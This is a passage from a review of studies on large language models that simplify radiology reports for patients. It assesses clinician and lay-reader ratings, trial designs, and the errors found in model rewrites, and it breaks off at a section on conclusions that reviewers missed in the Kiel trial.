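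The researchers then wrote a longer prompt that listed what to include, such as the position and size of each nodule. The share of points kept in full rose to 77.2%, and GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT with either prompt. Five other prompts that varied the request for plain language, for example by naming the patient's level of education, did about as well as the original. Telling the model what to keep seems to help, while more elaborate requests for simplicity don't seem to. But the longer prompt was tailored to lung screening, so a hospital would need a different one for knee MRIs.

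### Breast reports, from normal to cancer

Maroncelli and colleagues tested whether the seriousness of the findings affects the rewrite. They used 21 Italian breast reports, seven each from mammography, ultrasound and MRI. Each set had one report from every category of BI-RADS, the standard classification of breast findings. Category 0 means the assessment is incomplete, 1 and 2 are normal or benign, 3 is probably benign, 4 and 5 are suspicious, and 6 is proven cancer. They used almost the same prompt as the Munich study, with "a patient" instead of "a child", but a newer model, GPT-4o.

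Five breast radiologists from one hospital, with 2 to 20 years of experience, rated the rewrites. Their median rating was "agree" for both accuracy and completeness, but four of the five disagreed at least once that a rewrite's conclusions were correct, and a trainee strongly agreed that one of the ultrasound rewrites could cause harm. The radiologists read different versions, so it is hard to tell whether that rewrite was unusually bad or the trainee was unusually strict.

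Completeness ratings were significantly worse for categories 3 to 6 than for 0 to 2, while accuracy and harm showed no significant difference. Category 3 reports were rated worse than category 4 and 5 reports on all three measures. This is plausible because a category 3 finding is very probably harmless but usually needs an early repeat scan, and a rewrite has to convey both points. The reassuring nodule rewrite fails to do this. However, the study had only three category 3 reports, each rated by the same five people. The statistical test treats these 15 ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

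### Three free chatbots and one plain question

The researchers in these studies chose their prompts with some care, which patients may not do. Bozer and Pekçevik tried to reproduce what an ordinary user would get. In May 2025 they gave 100 reports from a hospital in Izmir, Turkey, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. They asked each chatbot "Can you explain my radiology report?" and kept its first answer, which gave them 300 texts. The paper lists the ChatGPT model as GPT-3.5, but OpenAI replaced that model in the free version in July 2024, so the answers probably came from a newer one.

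The reports were about half CT and half MRI, with 20 each from brain, abdominal, musculoskeletal, head-and-neck and chest imaging. The researchers excluded completely normal reports, which are probably the easiest to explain. They also excluded follow-up reports, which describe changes since the last scan and had caused ChatGPT trouble in Munich. Readers can therefore learn little from this sample about patients being treated for cancer, who get many scans.

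Two radiologists, with 20 and 8 years of experience, scored the answers jointly. Apart from PEMAT-U and the two readability formulas, all the scales in this table run from 0 ("no" or "incorrect") to 2 ("yes" or "fully correct"):

| Average score | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Understandability (PEMAT-U) | 89.6% | 84.5% | 73.7% |
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | 60.3 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
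| Gunning Fog Index (lower is easier) | 9.1 | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Anxiety-provoking language | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Language that admits uncertainty | 0.88 | 1.18 | 1.62 |
| Guidance for the patient | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Suggestions on diagnosis or treatment | 1.09 | 1.50 | 1.69 |

An answer scored 2 for correctness if it accurately reflected the key findings of the original. The average of 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.17, corresponds to 97 fully correct answers, three partly correct ones and no incorrect ones for each chatbot. That is a good result for a free chatbot and a six-word question, but it is imprecise, because three in 100 is compatible with a true rate of partly correct answers from under 1% to over 8%. Since the criterion covers only key findings, an answer that left out a minor finding or a recommended scan could still score 2. The radiologists did not rate completeness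 or harm separately.

Oddly, the three chatbots have identical averages and standard deviations for correctness, and the statistic that tests for differences between the five types of imaging is also identical. The same is true of anxiety. Perhaps the same few reports caused problems for all three chatbots. Or the radiologists may have given each report one score and applied it to all three answers, in which case the study can't show whether one chatbot is more accurate than another.

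Among the chatbots, ChatGPT gave the most readable answers, but they offered patients the least guidance on what to do next and were the least likely to express uncertainty. Copilot's answers were the hardest to read and the most cautious. Gemini and Copilot did not differ significantly on guidance.

Which of these scores are good isn't clear. A rewrite should admit uncertainty if the original report is uncertain, as with the possible glioblastoma in the Munich report, but the scale doesn't distinguish this from misleadingly adding uncertainty when the radiologist was sure. The score for suggestions is even harder to interpret. One of the researchers' examples is the remark that an antibiotic may be needed if a finding is an infection. Radiologists don't usually put such advice in a report, so the chatbot is adding it from general knowledge. Copilot added such advice most often, and the correctness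 score doesn't cover whether the advice was right.

Bozer and Pekçevik also found that Copilot's language varied in difficulty by type of imaging and was hardest for brain reports. This was the only significant result among 27 such tests. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two would be significant by chance, so the difference may not be real.

### Whether raters agree, and what they would release

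Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Sunshine and colleagues report how closely their raters agreed. When researchers do report agreement, it is often low. According to a review by Naidu and colleagues, Kuckelman and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4's summaries of 60 musculoskeletal MRI reports. Raters judged most of the summaries correct and some harmful, but the kappa for their agreement was only about 0.3.

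*Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports* (Tasneem, van der Pol and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Five models, since superseded, produced 500 rewrites of 100 reports. Two radiology fellows, with seven and eight years of experience, rated the rewrites without knowing which model had written which. They labelled each rewrite accurate or inaccurate, and rated several statements from 1 to 5, including "I feel comfortable giving the simplified version to patients without any supervision."

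| Model | Labelled accurate (average of the two fellows) | Both fellows comfortable with unsupervised release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 93.5% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 | 81% | 1% |

GPT-4 had the best accuracy but nearly the lowest approval rate for release. Length may be part of the reason, since the fellows found 90% of its rewrites too long and most of Gemini's concise. The models also had different prompts, so differences in their results may not come from the models alone. Even for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 29 of 100 rewrites lacked approval from at least one fellow.

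One of the two fellows accounted for much of that reluctance. For GPT-4, one fellow's median rating on release was 5 and the other's was 3, or "neutral". Across all models and statements, the ICC for a single rater ranged from −0.17 to 0.36, which indicates very low agreement. Tasneem and colleagues reply that the fellows directly contradicted each other in only 8.5% of ratings, and that one of them chose "neutral" more often.

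This is only part of the explanation. The version of the ICC they used is not affected by a constant gap between two raters, so a fellow who always rated one point more cautiously would not have lowered it. Ratings bunched near the top of the scale lower it, as in Salam and colleagues' study of heart reports. But the low values also suggest that the fellows often had doubts about different rewrites. If so, when a hospital has one clinician check each text, some rewrites will be approved or rejected depending on which clinician checks them.

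Tasneem and colleagues also had two AI models judge the rewrites. One, GPT-oss-120b, labelled 44 of Llama's 100 rewrites inaccurate, although both fellows had accepted those 44. Either the fellows missed many mistakes or the AI judge was far too strict. The researchers could not ask the fellows follow-up questions, so it is unclear which.

### Rare errors, known authorship and guesses about patients

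Even a perfectly consistent panel would have trouble with rare errors. Suppose one rewrite in 50 contains a dangerous mistake. A sample of 45 rewrites, as in Munich, then has a 40% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. If a dangerous rewrite is included, it barely affects the average. When 49 rewrites get a 5 and one gets a 1, the mean is 4.92 and the median is still 5. Pooling clinicians' scores from many studies makes the average more precise, but the average still barely reflects rare errors. Counts of individual errors are more useful for detecting them.

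Raters also usually know that an AI wrote the text. The radiologists in Munich and Rome knew that every rewrite came from ChatGPT, and Sunshine and colleagues printed its name above each summary. This could bias the ratings in either direction, since a sceptic will look harder for mistakes and an enthusiast may forgive them. Hiding the model's name, as Tasneem and colleagues did, makes comparisons between models fairer. To find out whether raters treat AI text differently, researchers would need to mix in plain-language versions written by radiologists and hide who wrote each one. None of the studies described here did this, so their ratings can't show whether a busy radiologist would have made fewer mistakes than the model.

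Radiologists are less able to judge what patients will find clear. They may recognise, as Magni and colleagues' physicians did, that patients and doctors need different texts, but they can misjudge which words suit patients. Radiologists in Munich marked "wear and tear" as odd language for degenerating tendons, although many patients would find it clear.

Sunshine and colleagues had four neuroradiologists and four patient volunteers read the same 30 summaries by GPT-4. The neuroradiologists said in 83% of their responses that the summary represented the original very or extremely well. Yet they objected to oversimplified language in 38% of their written comments, citing words such as "lump" for "nodule", "thinning" for "osteopenia" and "squishing" for a loss of height in the spine. The patients were satisfied with the terminology in 91% of their responses.

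Some of the neuroradiologists' objections were about misleading content. One summary called the vertebral artery, which supplies the brain, "a smaller artery in your neck", and a patient could easily conclude that a problem there was minor. Only someone with medical training would notice that. Whether "lump" is a worse word than "nodule" is a question for patients, and some shared the doctors' unease, with 13% of patients' comments asking for a more professional tone. Bozer and Pekçevik acknowledge that their near-zero anxiety scores also depend on radiologists' guesses about patients, because no patient read the answers.

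## Lay readers rate the original and the rewrite

Doctors can overestimate how well lay readers will understand a rewritten report. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, Erdem, Kirilmaz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite 100 reports from a Turkish hospital. Three senior orthopaedic surgeons then rated how well people without a healthcare background could understand the rewrites. Each surgeon's median rating was 5 out of 5, and all three gave at least a 4 to 98 of the 100 texts. The researchers also gave each of 100 volunteers from outside healthcare one rewrite to read. Only 47% of the volunteers agreed that they could understand its terms, and 56% agreed that they clearly understood the shoulder problem.

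These volunteers never saw an original report, so their answers can't show whether the rewrites were an improvement. Most researchers therefore ask the same people to rate both versions. A generous rater is generous to both, so the difference between the two ratings is more precise than a difference between separate groups, and the study needs fewer people. But reading one version can change how people rate the other.

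### Two studies from Bonn

Salam and colleagues set the pattern with their 2024 study of heart MRI reports. Their 13 readers each rated 20 original reports and three GPT-4 rewrites of each, 80 texts in all. On a scale of 1 to 5, the originals averaged 1.24 and the rewrites 4.20. The reports were in English, and the researchers recruited people with advanced English, so many were probably reading in a second language, which would make the technical originals even harder.

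Two years later, Proff and colleagues at the same hospital asked whether a model that runs on the hospital's own computers could do the job as well. GPT-4o runs on outside servers, so a hospital has to send its reports there to use it, which privacy law may forbid. Meta's Llama-3-70B and Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B are "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run locally.

Two radiologists wrote 60 fictional reports in German, 15 each for X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. Each report contained only the reason for the scan and the impression. All three models got the same prompt, with instructions to write at roughly an eighth-grade reading level, use five set sections, explain each medical term where it first appears and add no new diagnostic statements.

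Twenty-one people without medical training each read 12 of the reports in all four versions, 48 texts in total, and rated only how understandable each one was. Most needed about an hour. The researchers randomised the order of the reports and versions, and didn't tell readers which model had written which text. Two radiologists separately checked the rewrites for errors that could harm a patient.

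| Version | Average rating | Median rating | Average length in words | Texts with a potentially harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1 | 56 | Not checked |
| GPT-4o | 4.4 | 5 | 269 | 0 of 60 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.3 | 4.5 | 244 | 5 of 60 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 4.1 | 4 | 275 | 6 of 60 |

Readers rated all three models' rewrites much higher than the originals for every type of scan. They rated Mixtral's rewrites significantly lower than GPT-4o's, but Llama's ratings did not differ significantly from GPT-4o's. On understandability alone, a hospital could choose Llama and keep its data on site.

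The error column shows that one in 12 of Llama's rewrites contained a potentially harmful error, while none of GPT-4o's did. One example the researchers give is telling a patient that their cancer began in the liver when the report describes cancer that spread there from elsewhere. A lay reader can find that sentence clear even though it is wrong. All three models date from 2024, so we probably can't infer much about current models from these error rates.

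The readers could also have recognised the originals easily, even with the model's name hidden, because a 56-word technical note looks nothing like a 250-word explanation with headings. Salam and colleagues didn't try to hide which text was which, because the rewrites had an obvious explanatory style and quoted from the originals.

### 1,815 readers and three reports

*Self-reported comprehension of large language model-generated summaries* (Serna, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used fewer reports and more readers than the Bonn studies. It used three real reports of lung screening CTs from the University of California, San Francisco. One was negative, one showed no lung cancer but had complicated incidental findings, and one was highly suspicious for cancer. ChatGPT rewrote all three, and a radiologist checked the rewrites for accuracy.

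Over five days in July 2025, 1,815 US adults read the reports online. According to *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), they came from Prolific, a website that supplies study participants, and roughly matched the US population. This was a vignette study, in which people imagine that the report is their own. Jae Ho Sohn, the senior researcher, told RSNA that the team wanted everyone to react to the same reports, which wouldn't be possible if patients read about their own scans.

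For each scan, participants answered questions after reading the original and again after reading the rewrite. They had to identify the main finding and the next step, and say how easy the text was, how confident and anxious they felt, and what they would do. Their answers improved on all three reports. Most people had already understood the main finding of the negative scan from the original, so the rewrite could add little to that. The clearest gain was in knowing what should happen next. Many got this wrong after reading the two harder originals, and some still did after reading the rewrite.

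After reading the rewrites, more participants said they would wait for their scheduled appointment instead of trying to reach their doctor the same day. This could help the San Francisco primary care doctors, who are getting more calls about reports, according to RSNA. The shift was smaller for the suspicious scan, which is reassuring because a patient with possible cancer may have good reason to call.

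Anxiety also fell for all three reports, even the suspicious one. But Alarifi and colleagues, whose readers each saw only one version, found no clear effect on anxiety. Lower anxiety isn't always a good result, since the reassuring nodule rewrite would probably lower it too, by leaving out the follow-up scan. In Serna and colleagues' study, people felt calmer and also knew better what to do, which is more convincing than a fall in anxiety alone.

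More than half of the participants called the rewrite extremely helpful. In written comments, they most often asked for clearer guidance on the next step and how urgent it was. They also wanted to know about risk and prognosis, which a radiologist often can't determine from a scan alone.

The 1,815 people made 5,445 comparisons, so the results are precise for the three reports in the study. They might not hold for other reports, such as one with an awkward finding, or for rewrites that a radiologist hasn't checked.

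### What the second text gains from the first

Serna and colleagues always showed the original first, so before participants reached the rewrite, they knew what the scan had found and had seen the questions and most of the difficult words. Anyone who reads about the same lung nodule twice will probably understand it better the second time, even if the text hasn't changed. Anxiety may also fade after the first surprise. To separate these effects from the effect of the rewrite, the researchers would have needed a group that read the original twice, or one that started with the rewrite.

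The fixed order matches how some patients will read the reports, since hospitals are more likely to add a rewrite to the original than to replace it, and some patients will read the original first. For these patients, the study is right to measure what the rewrite adds. But part of the difference in ratings is due to rereading, and nobody knows how much.

Randomising the order deals with this problem fairly well, but it does much less about contrast, the tendency to judge a text against the one just read. As an invented example, suppose a reader would give the original a 2 if they read it first, and the rewrite a 4 if they read that first. The table shows what happens if the second text gets half a point more because it is familiar, or if contrast pushes its rating half a point further from the first.

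| Effect on the second text | Gap if the original comes first | Gap if the rewrite comes first | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Familiarity | 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 2 |
| Contrast | 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |

Familiarity with the content favours whichever text is read second, so giving half the readers each order cancels this advantage only if familiarity helps both texts equally. It may not, because reading a plain explanation first probably makes a technical report much easier to understand, while reading the report first may do little for the explanation. A randomised study would then slightly understate the benefit of the rewrite. Contrast widens the gap between the two ratings in both orders, so randomising the order doesn't remove it.

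Anand and colleagues had 61 patients each read one MRI report on an anal fistula and its rewrite, in random order. Patients rated the rewrite higher for comprehensibility, by 1.19 points for simple fistulas and 1.60 points for complex ones. The difference remained highly significant after the researchers adjusted for order, so order can't explain the improvement, though the contrast between the two versions might still have enlarged it.

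Ratings from people who saw only one version help show how large the contrast effect is. In Horr and colleagues' trial, where separate groups rated the two versions, the gap for clarity was 1.83 points. In the two Bonn studies, where everyone saw both, the gaps were between 2.6 and 3 points. The Bonn originals scored lower than those in Horr and colleagues' trial and the Bonn rewrites scored higher, which is the pattern a contrast effect would produce. Erdem and colleagues' volunteers, who saw only a rewrite, gave it an average of about 3.4 for understanding the terms and 3.5 for understanding the shoulder problem. Those averages are well below the 4.1 to 4.4 for Proff and colleagues' rewrites, although GPT-5 is a much newer model.

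These comparisons are rough because the reports, readers and question wording all differed, and some evidence points the other way. In *LLMs Simplify Radiology Reports for Patients*, Alabed and colleagues pooled the studies that compared both versions directly and found an average difference of 2.00 points, only slightly more than the gap between Horr and colleagues' separate groups. Contrast probably inflates the results of some studies, but it is unlikely to account for most of the improvement.

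Researchers who randomise the order could check this with data they already have by comparing only the first text each person read, since neither familiarity nor contrast can affect those ratings. They would lose half their ratings and the advantage of comparing each reader with themselves, but gaps this large should still be detectable.

### Many ratings from few people

The four patients in Sunshine and colleagues' study read the 30 original reports as well as the summaries. They were confident that they understood the original in 26% of their responses and the summary in 98%. They were satisfied with the time it took to understand the original in 23% of responses and the summary in 97%. The researchers counted every response as a separate data point, which gave them 118 per question and p-values below 0.001.

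But 118 responses from four people are not the same as responses from 118 people. A patient who is comfortable with medical language will be comfortable with most of the 30 reports, so each additional answer from her adds less information than an answer from someone new. Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula, where *r* is the correlation between two answers from the same person:

> effective number of responses = responses ÷ (1 + (responses per person − 1) × *r*)

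Each patient gave about 29.5 valid responses. If *r* is 0.3, the 118 responses are equivalent to 118 ÷ (1 + 28.5 × 0.3), or about 12, independent responses. Even if *r* is only 0.1, they are equivalent to about 31. Both values of *r* are guesses.

The formula applies to the percentages for one version. The comparison between versions is less affected, because a patient's general confidence influences both of her ratings. It is still affected if rewrites help some people more than others, and four people are too few to show how much this varies. Even if all four did better with the summaries, a simple test that counted people instead of responses would give a p-value of 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The four came from the health system's patient advisory council and were all 55 or older. People who volunteer to advise a hospital may be more used to medical documents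 than most patients.

In *Patient-centered radiology reports with generative artificial intelligence*, only two non-physicians rated the texts. Their average rating rose from 2.71 for the originals to 4.69 for the rewrites, again with a reported p-value below 0.001. The two raters didn't agree well, particularly about the originals, so the 2.71 could easily have been quite different with a third rater.

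Salam et al. and Proff et al. handled this better. They used linear mixed-effects models, which estimate how generous each reader is and how hard each report is, and allow for both when testing the difference. These models assume that a rewrite helps every reader by about the same amount. That assumption hardly matters for a gap of three points, but it could matter for the 0.3-point gap between GPT-4o and Mixtral if a few readers disliked Mixtral's style.

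Sunshine and colleagues also asked patients to state the main point of each text and compared the answers with a radiologist's, which would have been useful in the larger studies. The answers matched for 60% of the originals and 74% of the summaries. Agreement rose by 14 percentage points, compared with 72 for confidence. Part of the increase in agreement may come from reading about the same scan a second time. In 6% of cases, the patient's answer was further from the radiologist's after reading the summary.

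The patients were confident in 26% of their responses about the original reports but got the main point in 60%, so they underestimated how well they understood them. With the summaries, they overestimated their understanding. This is only four people, but if the pattern is general, a rise in perceived comprehensibility overstates the gain in actual understanding, because the ratings start too low and end too high.

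### Patients in hospitals and clinics

Nearly all the readers described so far were judging reports on other people's scans. In a pilot study at Emory University, published by Hanzhou Li and colleagues in the Journal of the American College of Radiology, 100 outpatients read about their own scans. According to RT Medical, a radiology software company, they enrolled in summer 2025 before their scans and later received a login to a web application. The application had a GPT-5 summary of their report, medical terms they could click for an explanation, and a video of an AI-generated presenter going through the summary.

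Patients' median rating of how well they understood their reports rose from 4 out of 5 before the study to 5 afterwards. They had signed up before the scan, so the first rating presumably referred to earlier reports. The second referred to the whole application, including its videos, although 48% named the summary as the most helpful part.

The starting point of 4 is far above the averages of 1.24 and 1.5 in Bonn. Patients know why they had the scan, and many will have had one before, so they may find a report on their own body less confusing than a fictional one about a stranger's heart. They may also overestimate their understanding when they have no plain version to compare with the original. In either case, the studies with volunteers probably make originals look worse than patients think they are. The fistula patients, who knew their disease, also saw a smaller gap between original and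 rewrite than the readers in Bonn.

Radiologists edited the Emory summaries before patients saw them, removing an average of about 25 words from each and adding 0.13. Either GPT-5 left out almost nothing important, or the radiologists overlooked what it left out. Lyu and colleagues found most omissions only by using a checklist, which suggests that the second explanation is at least possible. Patients seemed to value the editing. When asked about AI summaries that no physician had edited, 26% said they would be very comfortable with them and 28% somewhat comfortable.

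*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) covers far more patients. The researchers first had three LLMs simplify 320 radiology reports. All three improved readability, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, possibly did best. The researchers then tested simplified reports with 800 patients in a clinical setting. Patients' perceived and tested comprehension improved, and their anxiety fell.

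All these results were significant at the 5% level. With 800 patients, even a small improvement can reach that level, so significance alone doesn't show that patients would notice the difference. The researchers also found that the models' output was inconsistent and left out anatomical details. They recommend that radiologists use the models as a communication aid instead of letting them work alone.

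### Age, education and literacy

The study with 800 patients also found that patients with more education understood the reports better. Among patients with the same level of education, older ones understood them better than younger ones, which is a little surprising. Perhaps older people have had more scans and more conversations with doctors.

Erdem and colleagues found the opposite for age. Their older volunteers were less likely to say that they understood the terms (a correlation of −0.35) or the shoulder problem (−0.31). The two findings may not conflict, because Erdem and colleagues didn't compare people with the same schooling. If their older volunteers had less schooling, its effect would look like an effect of age. In their study too, university graduates gave higher ratings than people whose education ended at high school, on three of the six questions after correction for multiple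 testing. Proff and colleagues saw a similar difference between people with and without a degree (averages of 3.70 and 3.33 across all texts), but it was not significant with 21 readers.

People who understand a text less well seem to benefit more from a rewrite. Sohn Lab's *Advancing Patient-Centered Radiology Reporting with LLMs* reports that in Serna and colleagues' study, the largest benefits went to people with lower English literacy and health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information). People who rated their English as poor improved most in comprehension, and their anxiety fell further than other people's. People with low health literacy also had a larger fall in anxiety, but their comprehension didn't consistently improve more.

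Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because people who read well could already answer many of the questions from the original report and had less room to improve. The result is still useful, since weaker readers are the patients a hospital would most want to help. But the sample included few people with low health literacy, and everyone in it read English well enough to complete an online survey, so the patients who struggle most with written English were probably missing.

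A rewrite can therefore help less educated readers the most and still leave them understanding less than other readers. In Erdem and colleagues' study, volunteers who found health information hard to understand rated the rewrites lower on five of the six questions, even though the prompt had asked for a text that someone with a high school education could follow.

### Clear, but less trusted

Erdem and colleagues summarise a study by Berzolla and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models Improve Patient Comprehension of Radiologist MRI Reports*. By their account, patients understood the simplified reports better than the conventional ones and preferred them for clarity, but trusted them less.

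Patients may trust the rewrite a little less because they know or guess that an AI wrote it. Anand and colleagues, who concealed the origin of both texts, found no significant difference in trustworthiness for simple fistulas. Plain wording may also lower trust, because technical language sounds more like a doctor's. Or patients may have reasoned that the rewrite is derived from the radiologist's text, which would be a sensible reason to trust it a little less.

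Erdem and colleagues' volunteers had no original to compare with, and they were less wary. 72% agreed that they felt as if a doctor had informed them. This was the only question on which health literacy made no difference. Volunteers who found health information difficult reported understanding less of the text, but they were about as likely as the others to feel informed by a doctor.

The highest ratings in that study also deserve some caution. Three-quarters of the volunteers said the rewrite helped them understand what to do next, far more than said they understood its terms. But the prompt had told ChatGPT to explain whether the findings needed treatment, what doctors generally recommend, and what the patient should do or avoid. ChatGPT gave this advice without knowing the patient's symptoms or examination findings. The surgeons judged the text only as a whole, so nobody checked separately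 whether the advice was right.

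## Trials in which each reader sees one version

Researchers can rule out contrast and familiarity effects by splitting readers into groups and giving each group one version. Readers who never see the original can't rate the rewrite higher for improving on it.

### Splitting readers into groups

This design needs more people, because differences in how generous readers are no longer cancel out. If *r* is the correlation between the ratings one person would give the two versions, then for the same precision:

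> people needed in separate groups = people needed if everyone rates both × 2 ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.3, the study needs nearly three times as many people, and if it is 0.5, four times as many. Researchers can usually recruit that many, because the gaps between originals and rewrites are so large that about a dozen readers per group would often be enough to detect them.

The groups also have to be alike, so nothing about a reader should influence which text they get. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) recruited 576 people without medical training at a hospital in Mainz, Germany. Survey software gave each person one of ten texts at random, either the original or ChatGPT's rewrite of one of five documents, two of which were an MRI report and a CT report. Horr and colleagues printed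 equal numbers of two questionnaires, shuffled them and handed them out in order, without knowing which version came next.

Alternation is similar to random assignment, except that staff know which version the next patient will get. The first patient gets the original report, the second gets the rewrite, and so on. If the original is next and the patient looks frightened, a kind member of staff might not invite her to join, or might let someone else go first. The original would then go to calmer patients than the rewrite. Researchers call such trials "quasi-randomised" because the assignment is predictable.

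Randomly assigned groups can still differ, especially when they are small. In Horr and colleagues' trial, 44% of the people who got the rewrite were women, compared with 32% of those who got the original. In the rewrite group, 52% had never read a radiology report, compared with 42% of the other group. Chance often produces differences like these in groups of 50. The difference in reading experience probably worked against the rewrite, if it had any effect.

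Groups can also become less comparable after assignment if readers drop out. People who struggle with a technical text may give up on it, which leaves the more able readers to rate it. In Stephan and colleagues' study, completion rates were similar overall, with 81% of readers finishing the ratings for an original and 83% for a rewrite. For the CT report, though, 91% finished with the original and only 71% with the rewrite. If the people who left disliked the rewrite, its ratings are a little too good.

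Those who finished found the rewrites much easier to understand. Stephan and colleagues' test statistics imply that a randomly chosen rating of the MRI rewrite was higher than a randomly chosen rating of the original about 91% of the time, counting ties as half. For the CT report, it was 90%. The researchers counted each person's three comprehensibility answers as separate data points, which makes their p-values too small but doesn't bias the 91%. Readers of the rewrites also got more quiz questions right.

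### Cancer patients and their own CT reports

In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification*, Prucker and colleagues (2025) gave patients the results of their own scans, whereas the people in Mainz read about a stranger. In April and May 2025 they enrolled 200 adults with cancer (average age 64) who were having a routine CT to check whether the disease had grown, shrunk or spread. They alternately assigned 100 patients to read the original report and 100 to read a rewrite by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which ran on the hospital's own computers. A radiologist had to review each rewrite before the patient saw it.

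Patients rated nine statements on a seven-point scale. The statements covered cognitive workload (how much mental effort the text took), comprehension, and how useful the report seemed. The trial had no quiz, so "comprehension" here means perceived comprehensibility. The shares of patients who agreed come from the Technical University of Munich's *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (2025):

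| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 17% | 81% |
| Easy to understand | 9% | 80% |
| Helpful | 29% | 82% |
| Informative | 27% | 82% |
| Median reading time | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |

The journal article reports these differences as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds are the share of people who agree divided by the share who don't. For "easy to understand", that is 80 ÷ 20, or 4, for the rewrite and 9 ÷ 91, or about 0.1, for the original. The odds ratio is about 40, although only nine times as many patients agreed. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, Prucker and colleagues found odds ratios of 13.28 for overall comprehension, 5.46 for usefulness and 0.18 for workload, where a figure below 1 means less effort. In *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports*, Yee lists higher odds ratios for single items, including 42.2 for readability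 and 20.6 for clarity.

The confidence interval for comprehension runs from 9.31 to 18.93. That seems too narrow for 200 patients if each was counted once, so the researchers probably entered several answers per patient. A correct interval would be wider but still well above 1.

Alternation is a weakness of this trial, but it can't plausibly explain the results. To turn equal groups into 9% and 80%, staff would have had to steer nearly every patient who could follow a CT report towards the rewrite. A more serious weakness is that the trial was open-label, so patients could know which kind of text they had. Patients given a specially prepared plain version may rate it generously out of gratitude. Gratitude is less likely to explain the five minutes saved, though patients can also finish quickly because they skim or because the text leaves things out.

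Only 9% of the Munich patients who received the original report found it easy to understand, although they had cancer and many must have read such reports before. The Emory outpatients, by contrast, rated their understanding a median of 4 out of 5 before they saw a rewrite. Cancer CT reports are long and cover many organs, so they are probably harder to understand than the average outpatient report.

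### What the radiologists corrected in Munich

The patients in Munich rated corrected texts. Before correction, radiologists found these faults in Llama's rewrites:

| Fault | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Omission | 2% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Inappropriate addition | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

With 100 rewrites, each percentage point is one text. Half of the 16 faults were severe, but one text can have more than one fault, so between four and eight of the 100 rewrites had a severe one. A hospital that skipped the review would send those texts to cancer patients, who would probably find them as easy to understand as the rest. Prucker advises patients not to use a chatbot in place of a doctor.

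These counts also depend on what reviewers regard as a fault. In an example from the Technical University of Munich, the original report notes "a small pericardial effusion". The rewrite explains this as a small amount of fluid around the heart and says that the patient's doctor will decide whether it needs attention. It also adds "This is a common finding", which isn't in the quoted part of the original.

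Yee reproduces what appears to be the same case and captions the text shown as free of errors. The patient had a metastatic nonseminoma, a cancer that usually starts in the testicle. Small amounts of fluid around the heart are common and usually harmless, as the rewritten report says, but cancer and its treatment can also cause them, so the remark may be the wrong thing to tell this patient. A stricter reviewer could have counted it as an inappropriate addition.

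### One brain MRI report in a waiting room

Horr and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled trial with a less realistic task. Between June and December 2025 they approached 189 people in the radiology waiting area of the university hospital in Kiel, Germany, and 100 agreed to take part. The other 89 declined before assignment, so their absence can't have biased the comparison. But people who find reading difficult may have been more likely to decline, in which case the participants read better on average than the hospital's patients as a whole. Participants were 64 years old on average, and 22 had a university degree.

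All participants read about the same fictitious patient, whose brain MRI showed a meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. The report also described a cyst, traces of an old stroke, slight damage to the small blood vessels and thickened sinus lining. GPT-4o rewrote the report using rules that the researchers had based on established models of comprehensible writing. Participants did not know that AI was involved or what the study was testing.

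The ratings below run from 1 to 5. The last column converts Cohen's *d* into the chance that a random reader of the rewrite gave a higher rating than a random reader of the other version, again assuming the ratings follow a bell curve.

| Scale | Original | Rewrite | *d* (95% confidence interval) | Chance that the rewrite's rating is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 2.17 | 4.00 | 1.79 (1.32–2.25) | 90% |
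| Tone and trust | 2.83 | 4.03 | 1.31 (0.87–1.74) | 82% |
| Usability | 2.49 | 4.05 | 1.46 (1.02–1.90) | 85% |
| Overall impression | 2.05 | 4.21 | 2.10 (1.61–2.59) | 93% |

The 90% for clarity is close to the figures from Mainz, where the readers, reports and questions were all different. Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that readers rate rewrites favourably only because they see a confusing original next to them.

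Participants' comments are consistent with this result. One reader of the original report wrote that they "would have needed to Google nearly everything", while readers of the rewrite praised its simple explanations and language. The benefit did not differ significantly by age, education or medical background, but the trial was too small to rule out such differences. Only 11 participants had a medical background, five in one group and six in the other.

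The trial's main limitation is that it compares only two texts. With a hundred readers, it can show precisely that people rated this rewrite above this original, but it can't separate the effect of simplification in general from that of a good layout or a particularly dense original. The researchers acknowledge this, and note that a large difference was to be expected because they wrote one text for professionals and the other for patients. The Munich trial is stronger in this respect because its patients read 100 different rewrites.

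### Three inferences that two radiologists let through

Before the Kiel trial began, two board-certified radiologists, each with more than ten years of clinical experience, compared the rewrite with the original to check whether GPT-4o had added or left out relevant findings. The text they approved still contained three conclusions that the original did not support.

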